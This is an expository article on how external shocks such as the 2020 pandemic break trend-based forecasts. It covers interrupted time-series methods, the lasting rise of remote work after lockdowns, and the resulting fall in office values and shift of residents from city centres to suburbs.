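# When External Shocks Overturn Forecasts of Technological and Urban Trends

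## What a trend forecast assumes and how a shock breaks it

Trend extrapolation forecasts a series by assuming that it will keep growing at its past rate. Planners apply it to electricity demand, air traffic and office space. Forecasters of artificial intelligence apply it to AI deployment, meaning the use of AI by firms and people and the building of the computing capacity it needs, as distinct from what AI models can do. The method takes little work and almost no theory, and some trends do hold for decades. It goes wrong when the conditions behind the growth change, sometimes because of an external shock, a sudden event such as a pandemic or a war whose cause lies outside the trend. The best-known recent case is the pandemic of 2020, which sent office workers home within weeks and reversed the rise of city-centre offices.

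### The unstated condition

The simplest trend forecast assumes that a series will keep growing at its past rate. If the series stands at *x* today and has grown at a rate *g* a year, the forecast for *t* years ahead is *x*(1 + *g*)^*t*. The formula does not include the reasons for the growth. Office space in a city may have grown because firms were hiring, because clerks had to sit near their files and because trains could bring them in. A forecaster who projects the growth rate forward assumes that all three conditions will continue, usually without writing this down. *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy*, a paper in the journal *Omega*, mainly criticizes this omission. It argues that statisticians tend to forget that their methods depend on stable conditions, or fail to mention it, and so raise expectations that they cannot meet.

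Forecasters usually assume that the way the world is changing will continue, as the textbook passage *What can be forecast?* explains, and not that the world will stay the same. They therefore expect an economy with a history of booms and busts to have more of both. A model fitted to that history can cope with another ordinary recession, but not necessarily with a kind of event that the history does not contain. *Forecasting interrupted time series* (Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar, 2024) gives COVID-19 as its main example of an event that makes the future differ from the past, at least in the short term.

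Nor does a stated margin of error protect the forecaster, since the margin comes from the same model. *Seeing into the Future*, a text on forecasting, contains the warning that wrongly imposing a linear trend can make a forecast look more certain than it is. (In the example given there, almost all the outcomes between 1990 and 2016 fell inside the predicted range anyway. A wrong assumption can go unpunished for a long time.)

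The philosopher Karl Popper made the argument in general form in *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against the idea that history follows laws of its own. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces the main passages. Popper wrote that explaining an event requires a universal law and a set of initial conditions. A thread breaks, for example, because threads of its kind carry at most one pound and someone has hung two pounds on it. Trends also depend on conditions and last only as long as those conditions do. Popper's example was Marx's trend towards an accumulation of the means of production, which we should hardly expect to persist in a population that is shrinking fast. He advised continually trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear. A person who believes in a fixed course of history fails to do this because "he cannot imagine a change in the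 conditions of change". Popper also admitted that the possible conditions are countless, so a forecaster can list only some of them.

### What people mean by "inevitable"

A conditional forecast holds only if certain conditions are met, for example that no war breaks out. Popper argued that every extrapolated trend is a conditional forecast, even if nobody has written the conditions down. People who call a technology inevitable seem to be making a stronger claim.

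In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI agents able to replace human workers entirely are bound to come, whatever any one company decides. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. They conclude from past inventions that technologies appear soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, on different continents, discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and his colleagues also estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of GPT-4's level became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

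The essay does state its conditions, however. It says that inventions follow quickly *once the prerequisites are in place*. It argues that societies can hold back a technology that has close substitutes, and that they restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric plants do the same job for nearly the same price. Societies can also hold back, at least for a generation, a technology whose advantages come slowly, which is how the essay explains the case of human cloning. It grants that barriers can delay other technologies. Its claim, then, is that somebody will eventually build a technology if the prerequisites stay available, no close substitute exists, and adopters gain a large and quick advantage over those who abstain.

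In that form, each of the claim's conditions can be disputed. A rebuttal on the Cosmos Institute's blog rests on the point that people have steered technology before and may be able to do so again. The dispute is then largely about the last condition. The advantage that drives adoption is an advantage over rivals, so it shrinks if the main rivals agree to hold back together. The historical evidence also has a weakness, because a list of things that two people invented at the same time leaves out anything that was never invented.

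The larger problem for a forecaster is that Barnett and colleagues' thesis is that a technology will arrive "sooner or later". They compare restrictions to barriers in a stream, which only delay its arrival at the valley floor. A ten-year delay would be consistent with their thesis but would ruin any forecast of AI deployment for 2030. Their thesis also concerns whether a technology comes into existence. How many firms use it in a given year and how much capacity has been built by then each depend on separate conditions.

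### Shocks from outside and resistance from within

Growth itself can also change conditions. Feedback is resistance or scarcity that a trend produces. For example, as offices fill a city centre, rents climb and firms start to look elsewhere, or construction leads neighbours to organise against it. Feedback gets stronger as the trend continues, so forecasters can look for it in rents, waiting lists and planning objections, whereas they could not have predicted the date of a pandemic from office statistics.

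Many real events have both external and internal causes. Sornette (2026), in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, separates crises that come from outside a system from those that grow within it, and argues that the most important class lies in between, where stress builds up internally for a long time until a small push from outside tips the system over. *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences* lists the recession in the aviation industry among the events for which one has to weigh an outside cause, here the attacks of 11 September 2001, against structural problems that the industry already had. The same paper describes pure outside impulses as rare.

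Sornette suggests that a system's response can reveal which kind of event has occurred. A system already under strain reacts out of proportion to the push and recovers slowly, with strong after-effects. This helps identify an event afterwards but is a less certain guide beforehand, because one can find stresses before almost any crisis, and similar stresses elsewhere may have led to nothing.

He illustrates this with the conflict in Iran. Military strikes there looked sudden in the news, but according to reports from April 2026, Chinese analysts were using AI to follow and anticipate American operations from open data such as fuel movements and clusters of aircraft. Although the build-up was visible, the strikes were still an external shock to a trend such as the growth of air travel, which did not cause them. An event is external only in relation to a particular trend, and it can be the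 product of another trend that someone else is watching.

Economists who study long statistical series have to rely on an assumption to decide whether a shock changes a trend permanently. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, asked whether economic output fluctuates around a steady trend or has a unit root, which means that every disturbance has a permanent effect. Standard tests had favoured the unit root, but Perron showed that they are biased towards that result when a steady trend contains a single break. Using tests that allow for a break, he could reject the unit root for 11 of 14 long economic series with a break in 1929, and for postwar quarterly American output with a break in 1973. In this analysis, the crash and the oil price shock were the only shocks with persistent effects. The conclusion depends on Perron's assumption that both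 events can be treated as coming from outside the process that generates ordinary fluctuations, which is easier to accept for an oil price shock than for a crash on the economy's own stock market.

### Pulse, level shift and slope change

Perron's two breaks had different shapes. The series dropped suddenly in 1929, and output grew more slowly after 1973. Three shapes are enough for most forecasting purposes. A pulse is a temporary disturbance after which the series returns to its old path. A level shift is a lasting jump up or down, after which the old growth rate resumes. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate.

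An index that starts at 100 and grows 7% a year reaches 140 in year 5 and 197 in year 10 if nothing disturbs it. If a shock in year 5 is a pulse, the index falls 20% below its path for that year and then recovers fully. If the shock is a level shift, the index falls by the same 20% and never makes up the loss, but continues to grow at 7%. If it is a slope change, the index does not fall, but it grows only 2% a year after year 5.

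| Year | No shock | Pulse | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 112 | 112 | 140 |
| 6 | 150 | 150 | 120 | 143 |
| 8 | 172 | 172 | 137 | 149 |
| 10 | 197 | 197 | 157 | 155 |
| 12 | 225 | 225 | 180 | 161 |
| 15 | 276 | 276 | 221 | 171 |
| 20 | 387 | 387 | 310 | 189 |

In year 5 nobody can tell the pulse from the level shift, since both stand at 112. The two lasting breaks differ at first, but from year 8 to year 11 they stay within 9% of each other. In year 10 they stand at 157 and 155, both about a fifth below the old path, but by year 20 they have diverged to about 310 and 189.

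The two cases differ in their growth rates, 7% against 2%, but the difference is usually hard to see in yearly figures soon after a shock. Delayed purchases, emergency subsidies and restocking push growth up in one year and down in the next, and several years may pass before average growth is informative. A planner who knows only that the index is a fifth below its old path in year 10 has no basis for choosing between 310 and 189.

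Statisticians put both lasting breaks into one equation, which *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* sets out as follows:

*Y*ₜ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*t* + *β*₂*D*ₜ + *β*₃(*t* − *T*)*D*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

Here *T* is the time of the shock, *D*ₜ is 0 before it and 1 after it, and *ε*ₜ is random error. The coefficient *β*₁ is the slope before the shock, *β*₂ the jump in level and *β*₃ the change in slope. If a series grows by a steady percentage, *Y* should be the logarithm of the index, so that the trend is a straight line. In the worked series *β*₁ is ln 1.07, or about 0.068. The level shift has a *β*₂ of ln 0.8, about −0.223, and no change in slope. The slope change has a *β*₃ of ln 1.02 − ln 1.07, about −0.048, and no jump. Slower growth takes roughly 4.7 years (0.223 / 0.048) to put the index as far below the old trend as the sudden drop does. After that, the slower-growing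 index is the lower of the two, and the difference grows every year.

A shock can change both the level and the slope of a trend. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) list this combination among their possible patterns, along with a slope change that begins only after a lag. Level and slope can also change in opposite directions. In *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Ben-David and Papell (1994) found that in most countries they studied, decades of fairly steady growth ended in a sudden drop in output, but growth then ran at roughly double the earlier rate for many decades. Output eventually passed its original path and kept growing at the faster rate, so the long-run effect was the opposite of the initial one.

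### What would have happened anyway

The "no shock" column in the table is a counterfactual, meaning it shows what would have happened without the shock. In an invented example one can make up these values, but in a real case nobody observes them, so the analyst has to estimate them.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues estimated the effect of Italy's ban on smoking in public places, introduced on 10 January 2005, using 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events. They fitted the trend before the ban and carried it forward. Admissions after the ban were about 11% below the projected trend. They decided to model the effect as an immediate shift in level before they looked at the outcome, because an analyst who picks the best-fitting model afterwards is more likely to mistake chance for an effect. They also warn that other changes in the same years could affect the estimate, such as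 a new diagnostic test that Italian hospitals had been adopting since 2000. One remedy is to compare the series with a group that the event did not affect, though a worldwide shock may leave no such group.

The counterfactual line is thus itself a trend extrapolation, and the measured size of a break depends on it. Suppose that growth in the worked series would have slowed to 5% after year 5 even without a shock. The index would then have reached about 292 in year 20. An observed value of 310 is 20% below the original counterfactual but 6% above this one.

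Identifying hysteresis, an effect that remains after its cause has gone, also requires a counterfactual. An analyst has to show that the cause is over and that the series still differs from where it would otherwise have been. If people still work from home because of lockdowns that ended years ago, that is hysteresis. A lasting fall in admissions after the Italian ban would not be hysteresis, because the ban stayed in force.

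People study the office market after 2020, nuclear power and supersonic airliners because the forecasts failed. These cases can show the steps by which a trend breaks and the shape of the break, but not how common breaks are. To learn that, one would have to choose a set of trends before knowing their outcomes and count how many broke.

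## How lockdowns turned remote work into a habit

Forecasters predicted remote work decades before it became common. In the 1970s Jack Nilles, an American engineer, introduced the word "telecommuting" and argued that telecommunications could replace many journeys to work. In *The Third Wave* (1980) the futurist Alvin Toffler described an "electronic cottage", a home where people would do paid work by computer. Most office workers still travelled to the office for another forty years. *Why Working from Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021) cites figures showing that the share of people in the United States working at home three or more days a week rose from 0.75% in 1980 to 2.4% in 2010 and 4.0% in 2018. Americans did about 5% of their full workdays at home in 2017 and 2018.

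By 2018, a forecaster could have extrapolated from a long, steady trend. Remote work had grown from 0.75% to 4.0% in 38 years, or about 4.5% a year. At that rate, a share of 5% of workdays in 2018 would rise to about 7% in 2026 and would not reach a quarter until the 2050s. In *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report that the actual share in July 2026 was about 26%, and they equate the pandemic's effect with almost 40 years of earlier growth.

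### The jump and the level that followed

Most of these figures come from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which Barrero, Bloom and Davis have run online about once a month since May 2020. It covers Americans aged 20 to 64 with at least modest earnings in an earlier year.

| Period | Share of full paid workdays done at home, United States |
|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 5% |
| May 2020 | 61% |
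| Late October 2020 | 43% |
| November 2020 | 51% |
| 2025 | about 25% |
| July 2026 | about 26% |

In May 2020, 40% of respondents were working from home, 26% were working on their employer's premises and 34% were not working at all. The 61% peak is a share of only the work still being done, and it is so high partly because many people whose jobs could not be done from home had stopped working.

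The 2019 starting point is also uncertain. AEI, a think-tank in Washington, published a critique of charts that join the online survey to an older census series. The census asked how people had travelled to work in the previous week, with working at home as one possible answer. The joined line rises from 4.7% in 2019 to 61.5% in May 2020, and some of that rise may come from the change of question. In a later revision of their paper, Barrero and colleagues put the 2025 rate at 3.5 times the 2019 level, which implies about 7% in 2019. Continuing the old trend from 7% gives roughly 10% by 2026, and the measured rate is still more than twice that.

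Home working rose to a temporary peak, which had mostly passed by 2023, and then settled at a higher level than before. It is harder to tell whether the old growth has resumed. If home working used to grow by 4.5% a year, a rate of 25% should now rise by more than a percentage point a year, which it has not done. But the old series can also be read as a straight line that rose by about a tenth of a point a year. The survey could not detect growth that slow, because its monthly results ranged from 24.5% to 27.3% between November 2025 and March 2026 (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026, *Work from Home Rate*, published through the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis).

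### Why people kept what they had been forced to try

Most of the lockdowns ended in 2021 or earlier, so something else must explain the rate of remote work in 2026. Barrero and colleagues model a firm that can work traditionally or remotely and must pay a one-off cost the first time it goes remote. In an invented example, the firm earns 100 a year in the office and would earn 103 remotely, switching costs 20, and its managers look five years ahead. Switching would bring in an extra 15 and cost 20, so the firm stays in the office. Then a pandemic cuts what the firm can earn in the office to 50, so it pays the 20 and switches. When the pandemic ends, the firm could earn 100 in the office again, but it has already spent the 20. The managers now compare 103 with 100 and stay remote, an effect called hysteresis, even though their opinion of remote work has not changed.

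Few managers knew their own equivalent of the 103. The lockdown was a forced trial, a shock that makes people try something they had avoided and learn its value. Even if firms had guessed correctly on average, a trial would have increased remote work, because firms with good results would keep it while those with bad results returned to the office. Barrero and colleagues call this the tail effect. The increase is larger if firms had been too pessimistic beforehand, because more of them get better results than they expected.

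Survey answers suggest that people had been too pessimistic about working from home. Nearly six in ten of those who did so during the pandemic rated themselves more productive at home than they had expected, and 14% rated themselves less productive. On average, they rated their productivity 7.1% above their expectations. Employers planned to give the people who most exceeded their expectations 1.5 more days a week at home after the pandemic than the people who fell furthest short. These ratings are weak evidence of productivity, especially because respondents would on average have given up about 7% of their pay to work at home two or three days a week. They are better evidence that opinions of remote work changed, which is enough to keep the practice going.

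One study that the paper cites helps explain the earlier pessimism. Emanuel and Harrington studied call-centre workers at a large American firm and found that the same employee was 8% more productive at home. But those who chose to work at home before the pandemic were already 12% less productive than their colleagues. A manager comparing the two groups could easily have concluded that working at home made people less productive. The lockdown sent both more and less productive workers home, which removed this source of confusion.

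The time and money spent on working from home during the lockdown also gave people a reason to continue. The average person who worked from home spent 15 hours learning how and setting up a workspace. Equipment cost another $561 per person, of which employers paid 61%. Barrero and colleagues value the time and equipment together at 0.7% of a year's American GDP, counting the hours at each person's wage. Their estimate leaves out what firms spent on servers, security and software.

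The stigma around working from home also weakened. Before 2020, many managers regarded it as shirking. Two-thirds of respondents reported that people they knew had come to think better of it, while fewer than 7% reported that opinions had worsened. Managers have little reason to think less of an employee who asks for a day at home when half the department does the same.

Software improved too, but mostly after people had begun to depend on it. Office workers who went home in March 2020 used laptops, broadband and video-call programs that were already on sale in 2019. The share of new American patent applications that were for technology supporting remote work more than doubled between January and September 2020. The shock first increased the number of people using existing technology, which then gave inventors a reason to improve it.

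In 2021 Barrero and colleagues also expected a lingering fear of crowds to keep people at home. Only 28% of respondents expected to return completely to their pre-pandemic activities once a vaccine was available. Fear of infection is the only cause they listed that should fade by itself. If it had been a major cause, home working should have fallen further as the fear faded, but it settled above the level employers had planned.

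Those plans turned out to be a good forecast. Employees' reports of their employers' plans, averaged over July 2020 to March 2021, implied that 21.3% of workdays would be at home after the pandemic. A separate Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of business executives implied 18% in May 2020 and 15% in February 2021. All three figures were too low, but they were far closer to the actual 25% than any projection of the pre-2020 trend.

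### Learning without the lockdown

Two other explanations compete with the idea that lockdowns made remote work a habit by forcing people to try it. The first is that the pandemic only sped up a change already under way. Three experts argue this in the World Economic Forum's *Work from home* (2021), describing a revolution that had been developing for 30 years as technology advanced. The second is that people in rich economies would have changed their habits after 2020 anyway, for reasons unrelated to office closures.

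In their revised paper, Barrero and colleagues estimate that forced experimentation accounts for over 90% of the rise in remote work between 2019 and the years after the pandemic. That share comes from a calibrated model, so it depends on how well the model describes what firms and workers knew. A comparison group would be more convincing. Australia came close to having one, since some states spent far longer in lockdown than others, largely because of where outbreaks happened to occur.

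Ketter, Morris and Yu (2025), in *A new equilibrium*, compared home working in Australian states and territories with longer and shorter lockdowns, using a national household survey that followed more than 10,000 office workers from 2002 to 2023. Workers in Victoria, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory spent on average 143 more days in lockdown than workers in the other five states and territories. From 2002 to 2019, home working in the two groups had been almost identical in level and trend. During the lockdown years, the share of hours worked at home rose by 28 percentage points more in the group with longer lockdowns. In 2022 and 2023, after the restrictions had ended, that group's share was still 10 points higher, which is about half a day a week and 43% above the level in the other group.

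Longer lockdowns also had larger effects. The Capital Territory had 46 extra days of lockdown and showed no lasting difference. New South Wales had 90 and kept a lead of 8.9 points, and Victoria had 206 and kept 12.3. A general change in attitudes after 2020 would not easily produce this pattern. The pattern also counts against the view that the shift would have happened anyway, because the technology was equally available in Perth and Melbourne. The less affected states also went through the six-week national lockdown, so the comparison measures only the effect of the extra days. The gap had begun to narrow in 2022, and the data end in 2023.

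A much smaller shock helps separate learning from other causes of lasting change. In 2014 a strike closed part of the London Underground, and many commuters had to find another way to work. Larcom, Rauch and Willems, in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, found that some of them changed their routes permanently. Once the trains were running again, the old routes were as fast and as cheap as before. The commuters had bought no equipment, their colleagues' choices did not matter to them, and they faced no stigma for changing trains at a different station. The lasting change was therefore probably due to what they had learned. Some had been travelling by a worse route, perhaps for years, and found this out only when they could not use it.

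The Underground map helps to explain why commuters had not noticed better routes. It distorts distances, and the lasting effect was stronger among people who lived where the distortion was greater. Larcom and colleagues doubt that the time and effort of searching for a better route can explain the rest. In the working-paper version of *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, they argue instead that people experiment too little in normal times. A commuter can test another route alone, on any morning, and lose only a few minutes. An office worker who wanted to test remote work in 2019 needed a manager's consent and a team's cooperation, so it would be surprising if people had explored that option more thoroughly than the Underground.

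### When colleagues stay away

Much of the value of going to an office depends on who else is there. Monte, Porcher and Rossi-Hansberg (2025) built a model of a city on this idea in *Remote Work and City Structure*. In the model, working downtown brings useful contact with others who work there but requires a commute. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, workers in the model also pay to switch between remote and downtown work, for example by setting up a home office or buying a car. Under some conditions, the city can settle at either of two levels of commuting and stay there.

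A hypothetical city shows how lockdowns could turn remote work into a habit. Half its office workers always go in, a tenth never do, and the other 40% go in if a day downtown is worth more to them than the $15 commute. The day is worth $20 to them if everybody is there, and proportionately less if fewer people are. If all of the undecided workers go in, attendance is 90%, the day is worth $18, and they keep going. If none of them go in, attendance is 50%, the day is worth $10, and they stay home. Either pattern sustains itself unless something pushes attendance past 75%, the point at which the day is worth exactly $15.

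A shock that briefly cuts attendance to 80% has no lasting effect in this city, because a day downtown is still worth $16 and the missing workers return. A lockdown that cuts attendance to 50% or less has a permanent effect, even if nobody learns anything or buys a desk. In a smaller city with an $8 commute, the same lockdown would have only a temporary effect, because a $10 benefit is enough to bring people back. In this kind of model, unlike in a trend line, the size of a shock can determine whether its effect lasts.

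American data fit the pattern. Using mobile phone records, Monte and colleagues found that commuting trips in the largest cities had stabilised at about 60% of pre-pandemic levels, while trips in smaller cities had fully recovered. Coordination may explain the difference, but large cities also have more jobs that people can do from home, which would produce a similar difference without any tipping point. SIEPR's *For major US cities, the 'donut effect' persists* describes the movement of people and businesses from the centres of the largest cities to their suburbs, which researchers have linked to the same high rates of home working.

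Barrero and colleagues argue that people discovered a better arrangement, while Monte and colleagues argue that some cities are stuck with a worse one that nobody can fix alone. In their revised paper, Barrero and colleagues calculate that a return to the old pattern would lower output per hour, counting commuting time, by 3.5% and workers' welfare by 2.6%. *Remote Work and City Structure* estimates that cities that could settle at either the old or the new level of remote work lose 2.3% of welfare on average from the change. The disagreement seems to depend on how much office workers benefit from each other's presence, a benefit they don't take into account when they decide to stay at home.

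The two accounts also differ on what could reverse the change. If people stay at home because they learned that it suits them, persuading everyone to go in for a month should have little lasting effect. If they stay at home because others do, a large enough coordinated return could restore office work in a city, and it would then last without further pressure.

### Return-to-office orders

Since 2024 many employers have ordered staff back to the office, which provides a rough test of whether remote work has become a habit. Despite these orders, the share of American workers who spent at least part of their working time at home rose from 33.4% in 2024 to 34.9% in 2025, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data reported in Flex Index's *Mandates vs Reality*. Among those with a bachelor's degree, the share in 2025 was 51.4%.

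Return-to-office orders may conflict with actual practice less than headlines suggest. In 2021 most managers already wanted staff on site at least three days a week, and a three-day order still leaves two days at home. In Barrero and colleagues' surveys, employers' plans for working from home have stayed around 1.3 to 1.5 days a week, and actual practice has matched those plans since mid-2022. Employees would like about half a day more. In the year to August 2026, 62% of full-time employees worked entirely on site, 26% split the week between home and the workplace, and 12% were fully remote. Ending fully remote work therefore affects a fairly small group, many of whom may move to hybrid work.

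How much remote work appears to have lasted depends on how it is measured. According to the Statistics Canada figures in HCAMag's *How many workers are still working from home?*, 17.4% of employed Canadians usually did most of their work at home in May 2025, down from 18.7% a year earlier and the fourth yearly fall in a row. A person who moves from five days at home to two drops out of that count but would stay in the American one. The measure also mattered in Australia, where Ketter and colleagues found that only 11% of the lockdowns' effect on fully remote work lasted into 2022 and 2023, compared with 49% of their effect on doing any work at home. The habit that lasted is working at home a few days a week, and a statistic that counts only people who are mostly at home will make it look as if that habit is dying out.

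None of this shows whether a coordinated return would work, because nobody has tried one. A single company can order its own staff back, but its clients and suppliers may still be at home, so in a city like the invented one its order would seldom push attendance past the tipping point. Employers have also been free to choose whether to call people back, and those whose trial of remote work went badly were presumably the quickest to do so.

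Working from home may also be declining slowly among the Americans who do it most, even if the national average doesn't show it. People with a four-year degree did 34.8% of their paid workdays at home in 2023, 33.2% in 2025 and 30.8% in the 2026 data that Barrero and colleagues had collected by September. For people with a graduate degree, the figures were 36.0%, 34.5% and 32.7%. However, the survey's organisers describe the patterns by education as stabilising since about 2023, and the 2026 figures may change when the full year is included. If the rate for four-year graduates kept falling by about 1.3 percentage points a year, it would still be above 25% in 2030.

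## How remote work changed the value of offices and city centres

Employers need fewer desks when staff come in three days a week instead of every day. The lasting rise in home working therefore affected office owners, the banks that lent to them and the cities that taxed them. All three had made their plans during decades of growing demand for city centres.

### What planners and investors expected

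Before 2020, economic activity had been concentrating in the world's largest cities for decades, as Ramani, Alcedo and Bloom (2024) note in *How working from home reshapes cities*. Affluent, highly educated people had been moving back into cities since the 1980s, according to *Cities in a post-COVID world*, a 2021 academic commentary. Gyourko, Mayer and Sinai had explained rising prices in such places in *Superstar Cities*, a paper on American housing. The number of high-income households was growing nationwide, and because the most attractive places had little room to build, these households bid up prices there faster than elsewhere. This implies that the price gap should keep widening as long as the number of rich households grows. The explanation also depends on people with well-paid jobs in such a city having to live within a daily commute of it, a condition that was easy to overlook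 before 2020.

*After the pandemic is before the pandemic* describes a method city planners commonly used, known as "predict and provide". They projected births, migration and life expectancy, estimated the demand for workplaces, housing and transport, and zoned land accordingly. This method extrapolates trends, and one of its unstated assumptions is that people commute daily.

Before the pandemic, office investors could extrapolate from past rents. In *Work From Home and the Office Real Estate Apocalypse*, Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh (2022) calculated that before 2020, rents on new office leases in New York rose 6.3% a year in expansions and fell 11.9% a year in recessions. On their figures, the American economy is in recession about 18% of the time, so rents would rise by about 3% a year on average. Nothing in that record resembled mass remote work, and Gupta and colleagues' model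 assumes that people had previously given the shift of 2020 zero probability.

### How to value a building full of long leases

An office building is worth its future rent minus its running costs, with later years counting for less than earlier ones. The simplest way to calculate this is the Gordon growth formula, *V* = *D* / (*R* − *G*), where *V* is the value, *D* is this year's net income, *R* is the discount rate (the yearly return investors require), and *G* is the yearly growth of income. A building with a net income of $10 million, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 3% is worth $200 million. If income falls by a tenth, so does the value, to $180 million. If investors instead require 9%, the value falls to about $167 million, even if no tenant leaves.

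Gupta and colleagues first apply this formula by assuming that *R* and *G* will return to normal once the market has adjusted, so office values fall by the same percentage as office income. Lease revenue in 105 American office markets fell 15.3% in real terms between December 2019 and December 2023. But only 44.5% of the leases in force in 2019 had come up for renewal by then, and nearly all the other tenants went on paying for offices they hardly used. If revenue from the remaining leases falls at the same rate when they expire, the total loss will be 15.3 / 44.5, or about 34%. In New York, where only 32.7% of leases had come up for renewal, the same calculation gives 38%.

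The full model by Gupta and colleagues follows leases year by year. Occupancy falls slowly after the shock because only about one in seven leases expires each year. In a hypothetical building, tenants hold 90 of 100 floors. In a normal expansion they renew 85% of the space whose leases expire, and new tenants take 18% of the empty floors each year, so about 90 floors stay occupied. After the shock, tenants renew only 45% of expiring space and new tenants take 9% of the empty floors. These are the model's rates for New York in a growing economy. Tenants then hold 84 floors after one year, 79 after two, 75 after three and 69 after five. If every lease had expired in the first year, they would have held only 41 floors by the end of it.

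When tenants leave, an office owner's income after costs falls by a larger percentage than rent does, because the owner still has to pay for insurance, property tax and basic maintenance on empty floors. Gupta and colleagues put these fixed costs at 20% of rent, and the costs that vary with occupancy at 23%. An owner who collects $100 in rent therefore keeps $57. If a fifth of the tenants leave, the owner collects $80 and keeps about $42, so a 20% fall in rent reduces income by 27%.

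Gupta and colleagues used the stock market to infer how long tenants will keep giving up space, the hardest input to estimate. Shares in three listed companies that mainly own New York offices lost 36% in 2020. After allowing for the companies' debts, this implies investors valued the buildings about 23% lower. The model reproduces that fall if tenants' adjustment has an 87.5% chance each year of continuing into the next, which makes it last eight years on average. With this figure, the modelled value of all New York offices drops by 46.7% in 2020 alone. The rent that a full building could charge falls by 19%, and the amount investors would pay for each dollar of that rent falls by 34%.

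The estimate therefore depends heavily on how three companies' shares moved in one very unusual year. Gupta and colleagues note that share prices fell further between February and April 2020, and over the longer period to December 2023, so they consider their choice of period conservative.

The best buildings lost less value, about 27% in the model. Rents on new leases in the newest and most expensive offices held steady or rose. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to firms needing better offices to attract staff back. Older buildings lost tenants and rent.

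Demand for office space fell most among firms that allowed the most remote work. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, firms that expected staff in the office four or five days a week increased their space by 1%. Firms that expected two or three days cut it by 9%, and those that expected one day or none cut it by 41%. Technology firms are unusually likely to allow remote work, so other changes in that industry may explain some of the difference.

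### Why the estimated loss kept growing

Gupta and colleagues have revised their estimate several times. The trade-press article *Study Forecasts $500B Lost in Office Value* (2022) quotes the figures from their first draft.

| Version | Fall in New York office values in 2020 | Long-run fall in New York | National loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 2022 | 32% | 28% | $500 billion |
| Working paper, 2022 | 45% | 39% | $453 billion |
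| February 2023 | 45% | 39% | $413 billion |
| May 2023 | 46% | 44% | $506 billion |
| October 2024 | 47% | 46% | $557 billion |

The *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2026 with the same long-run and national figures as the 2024 version.

New lease data explain some of the increase, and changes to the model explain some of the rest. In the February 2023 version, remote work had an 82% chance of surviving each year, so it would last about five and a half years on average before office habits returned to what they had been before the pandemic. In the May version the chance was 94%, which implies almost 17 years. Gupta and colleagues inferred both numbers from the same fall in share prices during 2020, so the longer duration did not reflect new evidence that investors expected remote work to last. In the 2024 version they treated remote work as permanent and only the adjustment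 period as temporary. The 87.5% chance in that version applies to the adjustment period, so it is not comparable with the two earlier figures.

Each long-run figure is also an average over many simulated futures. If remote work lasted the whole period, the loss was 60% in the February 2023 version and 52% in the May version. In the 2024 version, the loss was 67% if the adjustment to remote work lasted the whole period.

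Botros (2023), in *The $500 billion 'Office real estate apocalypse'*, reported that the estimated loss in New York office values had been revised from 28% to 44%, and treated this as a sign that things were worse than the researchers had thought. The two intermediate versions had already put the loss at 39%. While the New York percentage was rising, the national figure fell from $500 billion to $413 billion. The dollar figures before May 2023 measured the expected long-run loss, while later ones measured the loss since 2019.

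Other estimates of the loss are smaller. New York's tax appraisals for 2022 valued the city's offices 17%, or $29 billion, lower than the year before, according to Bisnow's *New York City Office Values Take $29B Hit, Comptroller Finds*. Ladenburger (2025), in *Remote Work and Real Estate Prices*, estimated that remote work lowered the average price of American office space by 4.2%. Among the 50 largest metropolitan areas, San Francisco had the largest fall, 9%.

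Ladenburger models 234 metropolitan areas, where workers can move between areas and owners can build fewer offices when demand falls. Gupta and colleagues value buildings in a single market and do not model migration between cities. But Ladenburger treats workers as either fully remote or fully in-person, which leaves out hybrid workers, who now outnumber fully remote workers in the United States. This probably makes his estimate too low, but it is unclear whether it could explain a tenfold difference between the two estimates. Both studies find that office values fall, and in Ladenburger's model they fall in 94% of areas.

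By 2026 many of the old leases and mortgages were running out. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School, where he teaches, that owners were defaulting on office mortgages "literally every day". He was judging his own forecast, but the timing fits the lease model. He also described owners converting some old offices into housing and renting others cheaply to small firms.

### Where the residents went

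In *The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on Cities*, Ramani and Bloom (2021) first measured the donut effect, the move from city centres to suburbs, using United States Postal Service change-of-address records and house prices from the property website Zillow. They found a large effect in the biggest American cities, a smaller one in mid-sized cities and almost none in small ones. At the time, they thought the effect could reverse when the pandemic ended.

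For the 2024 paper, they and Alcedo added vehicle location data and Mastercard spending records for 118 cities around the world. The effect had lasted and had also appeared in cities such as Sydney, Berlin and Toronto. By then the 12 largest American cities had lost 8% of the residents of their centres, according to SIEPR. House prices in those centres had fallen about 40 percentage points behind prices in the suburbs. Cleveland, Indianapolis and Nashville, where fewer people work from home, had not lost many central residents to their suburbs. In the smallest cities, such as Des Moines, the researchers found no effect.

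Of the households that left the centres of the 12 largest cities, 58% moved to the surrounding suburbs and 29% to smaller cities. Another 9% moved to one of the other largest cities, and only 4% went to rural areas. Those who stayed in the region typically settled up to 10 or 15 miles from the centre.

Hybrid work explains this pattern. A person who travels 40 minutes each way, five days a week, spends 400 minutes a week commuting. For the same total, someone who goes in twice a week could live 100 minutes away, and someone who goes in three times could live 67 minutes away. A hybrid worker can therefore live further out but still has a reason to stay in the region, while a fully remote worker could live anywhere.

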